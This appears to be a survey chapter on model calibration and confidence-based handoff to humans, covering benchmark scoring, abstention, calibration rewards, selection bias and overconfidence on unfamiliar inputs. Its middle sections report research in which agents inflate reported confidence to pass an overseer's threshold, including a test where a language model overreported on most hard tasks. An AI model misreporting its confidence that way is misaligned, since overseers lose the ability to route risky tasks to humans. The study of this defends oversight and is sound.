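Benchmarks can also encourage a model to answer when it should abstain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that many benchmarks give credit only for correct answers. For example, the mathematics benchmark Omni-MATH treats "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

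Suppose a benchmark gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A model whose answer is right with probability p has an expected score of p if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so guessing raises its expected score whenever p is above zero. If its developer wants the best benchmark score, the model should answer even when it has only a 5 percent chance of being right.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and abstaining still scores 0, the expected score from answering is

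p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when p > t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 99 points for 0.99.

This is the cost-based handoff rule in another form. Compared with handing over a case, acting correctly saves c_h and acting wrongly loses c_w − c_h. If a review takes 15 minutes and a repair takes an hour, the system saves 15 minutes or loses 45. This 1-to-3 ratio gives the penalty for the 0.75 threshold. An ordinary benchmark sets the penalty to zero, which would be appropriate for an agent only if repairing its mistakes took no longer than a review.

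*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes that benchmarks state a confidence target in their instructions. A model can then follow the same policy at every target by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds the stated number. Without a stated target, the model's behaviour depends on an implicit threshold, like those that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured. The paper recommends adding targets to established benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which grades software patches as right or wrong, because a separate hallucination test would leave the incentive to guess in the main benchmarks unchanged.

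The new scoring alone would not make a model's confidence accurate. If the target is 0.9 and an overconfident model estimates 0.95 when its true chance of being right is 0.8, it answers and loses one point on average. Training on that score would discourage the error, but it would teach the model only whether its chance of being right is above or below the target. A reward that also penalized every handoff would strengthen the incentive to act.

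### Reasoning training and abstention

Many developers use the same all-or-nothing score to train reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the final answer 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. If the grading argument is right, such training will make models less willing to abstain.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some questions lack a necessary fact, such as the weight of a dog whose medicine is dosed by weight. Others rest on a false premise, ask about events after the model's training or depend on personal opinion. Part of the benchmark consists of ordinary mathematics and science problems with the context before the final question deleted. A response counted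 as abstention if it expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification or pointed out what was missing. A language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 88 percent of a sample.

Kirichenko and colleagues isolated the effect of reasoning training by comparing two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models were more accurate on answerable problems, but their abstention rate on unanswerable questions was 24 percent lower on average, and it was lower even in mathematics and science. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy further, while its abstention rate stayed level on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 produced mixed results.

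They also followed the model Tülu 3 through its training stages. On most types of question, abstention improved during imitation training and DPO, then declined after RLVR. DPO can therefore make a model abstain more often, even though it made models' probabilities less accurate in Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison. Human raters may well prefer an answer that admits a question is unclear, and a model can learn to give such answers without learning how likely its other answers are to be right. How often a model says "I don't know" is therefore weak evidence about its calibration.

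A reasoning model may produce signs that a question can't be answered and still answer it. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty in the chains of thought than in the final answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested five open reasoning models on mathematics problems that had been made unsolvable. When the researchers interrupted the reasoning and asked why a problem had no solution, the models often explained correctly, even for problems they would go on to answer. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activations could also tell solvable from unsolvable problems, mostly with over 80 percent accuracy by the end of the reasoning.

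Liu and colleagues used this signal to intervene while the model was running and encourage it to abstain. For Qwen3-14B, abstention on unsolvable problems rose from 54 to 78 percent, while accuracy on solvable ones fell from 66.6 to 65.0 percent. For the weaker R1-Distill-Llama-8B, abstention on unsolvable problems rose from 17 to 61 percent. A handoff rule based only on the original final answers would have missed information already available inside the model.

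Training can also reduce the problem, according to *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026). The paper first confirms that the weakness persists in newer models. Reasoning models from six families did worse at abstaining than at answering, whereas versions trained only to follow instructions tended to do better at abstaining. The reasoning models usually generated a sentence noting the missing information within the first quarter of their chain of thought, then continued anyway.

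The paper's remedy counts abstention as the correct response to an unanswerable question and lowers the reward in proportion to how much reasoning follows the first mention of the missing information. If that mention comes in the fifth of 20 sentences, the remaining 75 percent of the chain lowers the reward by 0.375 points, while a correct response is worth 0.5. In four models with four to eight billion parameters, this raised the abstention rate on unanswerable questions by an average of 0.175 according to the paper's results, although its abstract gives the gain as 14.7 percent. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 0.03, and the chains of thought became 44 percent shorter.

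Abstention also improved when the researchers rewarded only correct responses, without the penalty for extra reasoning. This fits the grading argument, since the reward gave credit for abstaining when that was right. However, the experiments used small models, and the test questions came from the same benchmarks as the training questions. The prompt also told the models that information might be missing.

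### Rewarding accurate confidence

Teaching a model to abstain from unanswerable questions does not give a handoff rule the number it needs. Damani and colleagues train that number directly, with a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes an answer and a confidence q. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

y − (q − y)².

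The squared term, known as the Brier score, penalises confident mistakes heavily and hesitant correct answers lightly or heavily depending on how low q is. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The expected reward is therefore

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

The reward is highest when the model's confidence q equals p, the probability that its answer is right. That reward is p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and doesn't have to trade accuracy for honest confidence.

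Some penalties for bad confidence can reward a model for being wrong on purpose. With a log penalty, an answer that has a 50 percent chance of being right scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, even when the model states its confidence correctly. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero scores 0, which is higher. With the squared (Brier) penalty, the uncertain answer scores 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 on average, and the deliberate error still scores 0.

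Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires a model to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the available evidence varied. They then tested the model on new questions of the same kind and on six other datasets, including trivia, science and mathematics.

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
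|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with a separately trained confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained with ordinary RLVR appears to have stated nearly full confidence almost every time. Its accuracy of 0.63 and ECE of 0.37 add up to 1, as they would if every confidence were 1, and its AUROC is exactly at chance. Recalibration could lower every stated confidence to 0.63, but a handoff rule would still have to treat every question alike. RLCR improved both the level of the model's confidence and how well it ranked correct answers above wrong ones. Temperature scaling applied to a single stated probability could not have improved the ranking.

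The new reward accounts for most of the improvement. Prompting the ordinary RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 even without that analysis.

The results in mathematics were less favourable. RLCR lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 on problems like those in training and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other subjects. But on the mathematics problems, a separately trained classifier had the same ECE of 0.10 and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67 for RLCR. Adding a short phase of imitation training raised the RLCR model's AUROC to 0.78 too, but lowered its accuracy on other subjects from 50.9 to 43.8 percent.

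These results all come from one model with seven billion parameters, which was much better calibrated on its training task than elsewhere. Its average calibration error on the other datasets was 0.21, so answers given with a confidence of 0.9 could easily be right only about 70 percent of the time. The HotpotQA-trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to incompatible answers when researchers asked it the same question repeatedly. On unfamiliar datasets, its average confidences in the different answers to one question often added up to more than 1.

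## How rewards and selection inflate reported confidence

Damani and colleagues' reward made reporting accurate confidence the best policy because nothing else depended on the reported number. Under a handoff rule, a higher number also lets the agent act without a human. If acting without a human increases the agent's reward, reporting the accurate number may no longer earn the most reward.

### The best report when approval earns a reward

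In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) analyse this conflict. An agent reports confidence r in an action whose true chance of success is p. It loses w_C times the squared error of its report, the same Brier penalty as in Damani and colleagues' reward, and gains w_A if an overseer approves the action. Let q(r) be the probability of approval. Leaving out a term that the report cannot change, the agent's expected payoff is

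w_A × q(r) − w_C × (r − p)².

In the simplest case, the overseer approves with a probability equal to the report, so q(r) = r. Raising r slightly then gains w_A per unit and costs 2w_C × (r − p) per unit. The two balance at

r = p + w_A/(2w_C),

or the agent reports 1 if that sum is above 1. If w_A/w_C is 0.04, reports are 0.02 too high. A constant bias of that size is easy to correct, but few designers would want the approval rule itself, which lets through about half of the actions that have a 50 percent chance of success.

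With a hard threshold t, the overseer approves every report of at least t and no others. If p is already above t, the agent has no reason to misreport. If p is below t, a small exaggeration costs something and gains nothing, so the agent either reports p or jumps all the way to t. The jump gains w_A and costs w_C × (t − p)², so it pays when

t − p < √(w_A/w_C).

With t = 0.9 and w_A/w_C = 0.04, the square root is 0.2, and the agent reports 0.9 for every task with p between 0.7 and 0.9. Setting w_C to 1 gives these payoffs:

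| True chance of success | Payoff from reporting it | Payoff from reporting 0.9 | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0 | −0.0225 | 0.65 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.0175 | 0.9 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.0375 | 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.0375 | 0.95 |

The weights that moved reports by 0.02 under the gradual rule now move some by almost 0.2, and every false report is about a task that should have gone to a human. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a handoff and 10 for an error, which puts the threshold at 0.9, and the tasks with inflated reports have true chances of success spread evenly between 0.7 and 0.9. They fail 20 percent of the time on average, so acting on them brings an average penalty of 2 per task, twice the penalty for handing them over.

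The trilemma in the paper's title concerns three goals: choosing the most useful action, reporting its true chance of success and always acting without human help. With a hard threshold, an agent can achieve any two of these, but not all three if the most useful action sometimes falls below the threshold. It can report honestly and accept refusals, inflate its reports, or switch to less useful actions that are safe enough to pass. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and a designer who wants hard tasks to reach a human willingly gives up full autonomy. The more important result is that rewarding autonomy leads the agent to inflate the reports that should trigger a handoff.

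Lovén and colleagues require each report to match that task's own chance of success. Calibration in the usual sense would not protect the threshold, because a constant report of 0.9 is calibrated whenever 90 percent of all tasks succeed, and it gets every task approved. A provider that is allowed a small calibration error can distort its reports even more. For example, a limit of 0.02 on expected calibration error (ECE) would let it raise a fifth of all scores from 0.8 to 0.9. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) show that, in their basic setting, a self-interested provider with such an allowance does best by overstating high probabilities, understating low ones and staying accurate in between.

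### Raising the threshold in response

An overseer who knows the agent's weights can compensate for the inflation by announcing a threshold of t + √(w_A/w_C). Suppose acting is worthwhile above t = 0.75 and w_A/w_C is 0.04, which gives an announced threshold of 0.95. The agent then reports 0.95 for tasks with p between 0.75 and 0.95, so they pass. For tasks with p below 0.75, the penalty for reporting 0.95 outweighs the gain, so those tasks don't pass and every decision is right even though many reports are false.

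Lovén and colleagues prove that no threshold can do this when the sum is above 1. In the example with t = 0.9, the overseer would have to announce 1.1. Even at a threshold of 1, the agent would claim certainty for tasks with p above 0.8, and those between 0.8 and 0.9 would wrongly pass. The correction is least available where errors do the most harm. At t = 0.99, it works only if w_A/w_C is at most 0.0001. It also assumes that approval is worth the same on every task, since a larger reward makes a larger overstatement worthwhile.

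Detecting inflated confidence by comparing reports with outcomes is slow, because the number of outcomes needed grows as 1/Δ², where Δ is the size of the inflation. By the paper's bound, about 600 outcomes are enough to detect an inflation of 0.1 with at most a 5 percent chance of either a false alarm or a miss, and about 15,000 are enough for an inflation of 0.02.

### An experiment that selects answers for approval

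Lovén and colleagues tested these predictions by selecting among a model's answers. They drew up to 32 answers from Qwen-2.5-7B for each of 100 tasks in arithmetic, factual knowledge and programming. They measured the confidence in an answer as the geometric mean of its token probabilities. A program given each answer's correctness then kept the highest-payoff answer to each task, counting both the Brier penalty and the reward for reaching the threshold. They tested 540 configurations, varying the number of answers, the ratio w_A/w_C (from 0 to 4), the threshold and the random seed.

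With 32 answers to choose from, raising the ratio from 0 to 4 increased the average squared error of the confidence by 41 percent, from about 0.27 to 0.39, an effect size of 1.10 standard deviations. The selected scores also clustered just above the threshold. On tasks that the model got right less than 70 percent of the time, 66 percent of selected answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8 when the threshold was 0.7, compared with 19 percent without selection. Inflation on these tasks grew with the approval reward and levelled off once the ratio reached 1, consistent with the formula for a hard threshold. Gemma 2 and Yi, two other models with nine billion parameters, showed the same pattern, with effect sizes of 0.76 and 1.06 for the first comparison.

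The largest reported effect, 5.35 standard deviations, is the difference in inflation between tasks below the threshold and tasks above it. It is little evidence of the incentive's influence, because it was just as large when the program picked answers at random. Qwen was already more overconfident on hard tasks. Overall, the experiment shows that a selection rule that rewards crossing a threshold selects answers that cross it. No model learned to inflate its confidence, so whether training would produce this behaviour remains untested.

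### Whether an agent has this incentive

A developer can unintentionally reward an agent for getting approval. Suppose a developer uses Damani and colleagues' reward but counts every task that goes to a human as unsolved. The agent earns its point for a correct answer only if its reported confidence reaches the threshold. If the threshold is 0.9 and the agent's chance of being correct is p, reporting 0.9 instead of p gains p on average and loses (0.9 − p)². The agent therefore maximizes its reward by reporting 0.9 on every task where p is between 0.33 and 0.9.

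The agent has no incentive to inflate its confidence if it is also penalized for its mistakes. If each approval earns it c_h, the loss avoided by not handing off, and each wrong action loses it c_w, approval is worth c_w × (p − t) on average, which is negative for every task below the threshold. Inflating a report to get such a task approved would then lower the agent's expected reward. Lovén and colleagues' model rules out this penalty because an approved action never earns less than a refused one. The incentive to inflate arises, as with benchmarks that reward guessing, because the reward penalizes errors too little.

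The model also assumes that the agent knows p exactly. No language model does, and this ignorance can make the inflation more harmful. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a 0.6 chance of success, the other half are certain to succeed, and the ratio is again 0.04. An agent that can tell them apart reports 0.6 for the uncertain tasks, because 0.9 is too far from 0.6 to be worth claiming. An agent that can't tell them apart estimates 0.8 for every task, reports 0.9 and acts on them all.

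Training that favours higher payoffs can push reports upward even if the agent never calculates its best report, although a hard threshold may hinder this. For a task with p = 0.75, moving the report to 0.76 lowers the payoff, so training that makes only small changes may never reach the higher payoff at 0.9. Training that samples a wide range of reports is more likely to reach it.

### Commitment and separation of roles

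Lovén and colleagues propose two solutions. In one, called commitment, the overseer decides in advance which tasks the agent may handle alone, sends the rest to a competent human or a stronger system, and blocks any departure from this arrangement. The agent would still gain from inflating its reported confidence, so the proof has to assume that the overseer can enforce honest reports. This is a strong assumption when detecting a small inflation takes thousands of outcomes.

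Separating the roles means that one component chooses the action and another, the critic, reports the confidence. The critic is rewarded only for accuracy, so it gains nothing from approval. Using an assessor independent of the agent follows the same principle. The proof assumes that the critic knows p as well as the agent does. Small errors also affect the handoff more than they affect the critic's score. Halving the critic's errors cuts its calibration penalty to a quarter but only about halves the number of tasks it wrongly lets through.

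### When reputation is the only restraint

Many users don't score an agent's confidence, but they may stop relying on an agent that fails. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study how far this risk keeps agents from overstating their confidence. In each of the game's two rounds, a user either does a task herself or pays an agent a fee to attempt it, whether or not it succeeds. The agent knows whether the task is easy or hard for it, and reports high or low confidence. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how often it gets easy tasks, and she updates her beliefs about both after the first round. She sees whether the agent succeeded only if she delegated.

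An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. Honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium in this game. If the user expected honesty, she would blame any failure on bad luck, so the agent could report high confidence on a hard task and collect the fee without damaging its reputation.

The strength of the restraint depends on what a failure would do. If the user trusts the agent enough to forgive one, the agent reports high confidence on every hard task. If a failure would end her trust but a success would not, the agent has to weigh this round's fee against the next. Let δ be the weight on the present fee, 1 − δ the weight on the next one, and s the chance of success on a hard task. Overreporting gains δ and puts (1 − δ) × (1 − s) at risk, so the agent always overreports when

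δ/(1 − δ) > 1 − s.

With s = 0.15, this happens when δ is above 0.46. A more patient agent still overreports its confidence on some hard tasks, because if it never did, the user would go back to forgiving failures. An agent can also have a reason to underreport, since a refused task leaves no evidence of failure, but only if the user believes honest agents are a minority.

Arghal and colleagues then put the language model gpt-oss-120b in the agent's position. The prompt stated the model's true chance of success, either 0.85 (an easy task) or 0.15 (a hard one), so a false report could not come from a poor estimate. A user who knew the true chance would delegate only if it was above 0.6. In about 4,000 responses, covering 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and δ, the model reported 0.85 on 56 percent of the hard tasks and 0.15 on only 2 percent of the easy ones. When the theory predicts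 that it will always overreport, it did so 72 percent of the time, partly because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

The prompt also told the model that it was a strategic agent and should maximise its payoff, so the 56 percent doesn't estimate how often it would misreport without those instructions. The rate ranged from 56 to 86 percent across five differently worded versions of the prompt.

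In a second test, the same model judged its own chances of being right on 478 multiple-choice mathematics questions. Asked only for an answer and a confidence, it gave an average confidence of 0.82 and was right 73 percent of the time. Playing the game widened the gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.10 to 0.19, and narrowed the difference between its average confidence in right answers and in wrong ones from 0.29 to 0.14. Among answers with a confidence of at least 0.9, 87 percent were correct outside the game and 74 percent in it, so a handoff rule that accepted answers at that threshold would let through about twice the share of errors in the game.

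Knowing how the agent reports its confidence only partly helps the user. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks are easy for the agent, and it reports high confidence on all of these and on 56 percent of the 80 hard ones. It then reports high confidence on about 65 tasks but would succeed on only 37 percent of them. A trusting user delegates all 65. A user who knows the pattern does every task herself and loses the benefit of delegating the 20 easy ones. Arghal and colleagues calculate that, under the behaviour they measured, a trusting user loses 68 percent of what she would gain by delegating to an honest agent, and that 71 percent of this loss would remain if she knew the reporting pattern. Like grouping regret, the remaining loss occurs because tasks with the same reported confidence call for different decisions.

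### How selection inflates confidence without an incentive

Selection can also inflate confidence, even when the agent isn't rewarded for getting approval. An agent that drafts several plans and keeps the one it scores highest will tend to keep a plan whose score is too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this effect the optimizer's curse.

Suppose an agent drafts ten plans for a task, each with a 0.7 chance of success, and scores each plan by estimating that chance. The scores are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of ten such errors averages about 1.54 standard deviations, so the highest score averages about 0.85. If the agent hands a task to a human when its best plan scores below 0.8, a single plan would pass only 16 percent of the time. The best of ten falls below 0.8 only if all ten do, which has a probability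 of 0.841¹⁰, or about 0.18. The agent therefore acts on its own 82 percent of the time, even though all ten plans should go to a human.

Drafting more plans increases the bias. With 30 plans it reaches about two standard deviations, as Muehlhauser (2011) noted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, and the highest score averages 0.90. The bias is smaller when some plans really are better than others. In Smith and Winkler's (2007) corrected figures for a choice among three equally good options, the winning estimate is 0.85 standard deviations too high on average. The bias falls to 0.54 when the options' true values are one standard deviation apart and to 0.21 when they are two apart. A simulation error in their original paper had put these last two figures at 0.22 and 0.05.

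Keeping the highest-scoring plan can still be the right choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper about randomised experiments, points out that a decision-maker who picks the best option has no regret, no matter how wrong its estimated value is. The agent with ten equal plans loses nothing by picking any of them. The harm comes from comparing the winning score with a threshold, because the result depends on the score's value as well as its rank.

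Choosing the highest-scoring of several plans can inflate confidence even when the scores on individual plans are calibrated. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. Any plan for an easy task succeeds 90 percent of the time, and any plan for a hard one succeeds 50 percent of the time. A scorer gives a high mark to 80 percent of the plans for easy tasks and 20 percent of the plans for hard ones. Plans with a high mark succeed 82 percent of the time, so their calibrated confidence is 0.82. With one plan per task and a confidence threshold of 0.8, the agent acts on half of the tasks and succeeds on 82 percent of them. With ten plans per task, almost every easy task and 89 percent of the hard ones have at least one plan with a high mark. The agent then acts on 95 percent of the tasks, still with a confidence of 0.82, but succeeds on only 71 percent of them.

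*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a more extreme case. A model that is accurate and calibrated on past data predicts a large benefit from the treatment it ranks highest, but that treatment has no benefit. Searching for the highest predicted benefit leads to treatments with little past data, where the model's errors are largest. Using separate samples to choose the treatment and to estimate its benefit doesn't remove the bias in this case.

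Lovén and colleagues' experiment offers some evidence from a language model. With no approval reward, choosing among 32 answers cut the average squared error of the confidence from about 0.55 to 0.27. But the program making the choice knew which answers were correct, and an agent choosing among its own plans doesn't have that knowledge. When the researchers replaced this knowledge with a formula based only on the model's confidence, the selected answers had an average confidence of 0.96, whatever the approval reward. Their average squared error was 0.60, slightly worse than with no selection.

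Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which treats each score as noisy evidence and moves it toward the value expected beforehand. If the true chances of success for such plans vary around 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the scoring errors are equally large, the correction moves each score halfway. A score of 0.85 becomes 0.775 and no longer passes a threshold of 0.8. But the value expected beforehand has to suit the task. In the earlier example, the confidence of 0.82 already accounts for the average mix of easy and hard tasks, yet it is still too high after selection. About eight in ten plans get a high mark on an easy task and only two in ten on a hard one, so an agent could use the other nine plans' marks to correct its confidence, unless it kept only the best score.

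## Why confidence can stay high on unfamiliar inputs

Confidence can also be wrong when no reward or selection inflates it, because the input is unlike anything in the training data. Ordinary training lowers a classifier's loss on the training examples, and its behaviour on other inputs depends on how it happens to extend what it learned from them. This gives little reason to expect the classifier to become less confident as inputs become less familiar, so a handoff rule based on confidence may not send the strangest cases to a human.

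### A score gap that grows with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of classifier, the ReLU network, makes predictions with nearly 100% confidence on inputs far enough from its training data. Each unit in a ReLU network passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the score for each class (its logit) is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

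Multiplying all of an input's values by a growing number α moves it outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line never returns to one it has left, and because there are finitely many regions, it eventually stays in one. From then on, each class score changes at a constant rate as α grows. The gap between the score with the highest rate and the others grows without limit, so that class's probability tends to 1. The proof fails only where two classes have exactly the same rate. Hein and colleagues assume that no two classes have identical weights within a region, which they consider a very weak condition. Ties then occur only in exceptional directions.

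Suppose a classifier uses a single input x to choose between two classes. Its training examples lie between −4 and 4, and the difference between its two class scores is 0.5x. For positive x, its confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−0.5x)).

| x | Score gap | Confidence | Confidence at a temperature of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.993 |
| 40 | 20 | above 0.99999 | 0.99995 |

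At x = 20, the input is five times as far out as the farthest training example, yet the classifier is almost certain. A temperature of 2 halves the gap between the class scores, but the classifier still reaches any given confidence at twice the distance. Raising the handoff threshold also only moves the cutoff farther out. Even at a threshold of 0.999, the system acts on every x above about 14.

In a radial-basis network, by contrast, confidence is low on inputs far from the training data. Each score is a weighted sum of terms that shrink rapidly with distance from a particular training example. Far from all the examples, every score is close to zero, so with K classes each has a probability of about 1/K. For example, if the gap between two classes' scores is 2 at a training example and falls in proportion to e^(−d²) at distance d, the confidence is 0.88 at the example, 0.68 at a distance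 of 1 and 0.51 at a distance of 2. A handoff rule based on confidence would therefore send distant inputs to a human without a separate check for them. Hein and colleagues prove that radial-basis networks have low confidence far from the training data, and describe achieving this in other neural networks as an important open problem.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to language models because it requires inputs that can grow without limit, and a language model receives tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, also point out that layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network for each input, keeps the class scores bounded. Batch normalisation doesn't prevent the problem because it bounds the scores only on the training data. Most language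 models use layer normalisation or something similar, but bounded scores can still produce too much confidence. A maximum gap of 10 between the scores of two classes, for example, allows a confidence of 0.99995. A language model's confidence on unfamiliar inputs therefore has to be measured.

### Confidence on images of the wrong kind

Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not strictly cover images either. Hein and colleagues therefore measured the average confidence of several classifiers on images that belonged to none of their classes. The researchers made the noise images in the table by smoothing random or scrambled pixels.

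| Training images | Own test images | Unfamiliar images | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.99 | 0.82 on letters, 0.65 on clothing | 0.46 |
| House numbers | 0.98 | 0.73 on animals and vehicles | 0.72 |
| Ten kinds of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 0.95 | 0.80 on house numbers, 0.74 on classrooms | 0.83 |

Confidence fell on unfamiliar images, but often not by much, and the size of the drop did not match how strange the images were. The CIFAR-10 classifier was more confident about noise than about photographs of classrooms. A confidence threshold that accepted 95 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images also accepted 78 percent of the house-number images, even though the AUROC for telling the two sets apart was 0.85.

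The researchers also multiplied noise images by a growing factor until the classifier was 99.9 percent confident. The median factor needed was 1.5 for the digit classifier and 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 classifier. After they brought the pixel values back into the valid range, at least 98.7 percent of the images still had a confidence above 95 percent, so the effect behind the theorem can also occur within the pixel range of real images.

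Hein and colleagues then trained classifiers to give low confidence on noise, including the nearby images on which confidence was highest. The CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.10 on noise and from 0.80 to 0.26 on house numbers. Its average confidence stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look similar to the training images but show other things. Training a classifier to give low confidence on very strange inputs may therefore not lower its confidence on slightly unfamiliar ones, which are probably more common in use.

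### Ordinary drift

Most changes in a system's inputs leave the correct answer among the model's options, but the model picks it less often. For example, a camera lens gets dirty, customers start asking about a new product, or a company moves its code to a new framework. The model would stay calibrated if its confidence fell as much as its accuracy.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths to two sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet. They also replaced a growing share of the entries in a dataset of online ad clicks with random ones. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the alterations increased, whichever method produced the confidence. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) across the altered versions of each dataset. The upper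 quartile is the ECE that a quarter of the versions exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median / upper quartile | ImageNet, median / upper quartile | Ad clicks, median / upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected network | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Average of ten networks | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.100 / 0.141 |

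Temperature scaling, fitted on unaltered data, worked well for small shifts, but its calibration error grew considerably with larger ones. On the advertising data, it was slightly worse than no correction. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks (an ensemble) worked best on the photographs, but had no advantage in expected calibration error (ECE) on the advertising data. Good calibration on ordinary test data didn't usually carry over to shifted data, so a designer can't choose a method based on an ordinary test alone.

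These were small models by current standards, but language models show a similar weakness. Damani and colleagues' model, for example, was much worse calibrated on other datasets than on questions like those in its training. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested reasoning models on mathematics problems in languages other than those used for calibration. Confidence from token probabilities had an ECE of 0.14, and the paper's method, based on agreement between answers, reduced this to 0.08. Both figures were measured after the change of language, so they don't show how much of the error the change caused.

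The same paper gives a clearer example of a correction that fails to transfer. One version of its method learned how token probabilities relate to agreement between answers. It had a low ECE on familiar data but did worse than the raw token probabilities when the researchers moved it between sets of mathematics problems. The paper attributes this to the relationship changing between datasets. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters to give their confidence before and after reasoning about mathematics problems, then tested them on science and trivia questions. The training improved calibration on the new questions, but the paper still describes calibration on unfamiliar data as challenging.

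A shift to harder inputs may make a model more overconfident, while a shift to easier ones may make it less overconfident or even underconfident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that commercial models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), which compared corrections for four open models with and without a shift in the data, calls overconfidence the dominant failure.

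Drift, like any other calibration error, does no harm until a success rate crosses the handoff threshold. The system's confidence scores may look the same before and after, so the difference shows up only in the outcomes.

### High uncertainty and unfamiliarity are different properties

Many methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs look for low confidence or a related sign of uncertainty. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this approach is mistaken in principle. A classifier's uncertainty is about which of its known labels fits the input, not whether the input comes from a different source than the training data. Training a model to separate cats from dogs gives it no reason to learn what separates both from airplanes. If an airplane has the features that set cats apart from dogs, the classifier will confidently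 label it a cat.

A model's confidence can be low on a familiar input if the input is ambiguous, such as a photograph of a desk that shows both a keyboard and a mouse when only one label is allowed. Confidence can be high on an unfamiliar input that closely matches one label's features. A handoff rule based on confidence therefore hands over the desk photograph and leaves the unfamiliar input with the model.

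Li and colleagues found both errors in experiments. They trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and showed it dogs. It confidently classified the dogs as trucks, with almost the same distribution of confidence as for real trucks, so no threshold could separate the two. Large networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet did no better than chance at recognising pictures of striped textures as unfamiliar. They also selected ImageNet photographs to which several labels applied. The models were unusually uncertain about these photographs, although the classes were familiar, and uncertainty separated them from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

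In a broader test of 14 models on three collections of unfamiliar images, a threshold that accepted 95 percent of ordinary ImageNet images also accepted 66.5 percent of the unfamiliar ones on average. The largest model, trained on internet-scale data, still accepted between 45 and 56 percent of the unfamiliar images, depending on the collection.

Suppose a system with a handoff rule receives 1,000 images, 50 of which show something outside the known classes. The system acts on about 902 of the 950 familiar images and 33 of the unfamiliar ones. If it is wrong about 3 percent of the familiar images it accepts, it makes 27 errors on them. It also makes 33 errors on the unfamiliar images, because none of the available labels is right.

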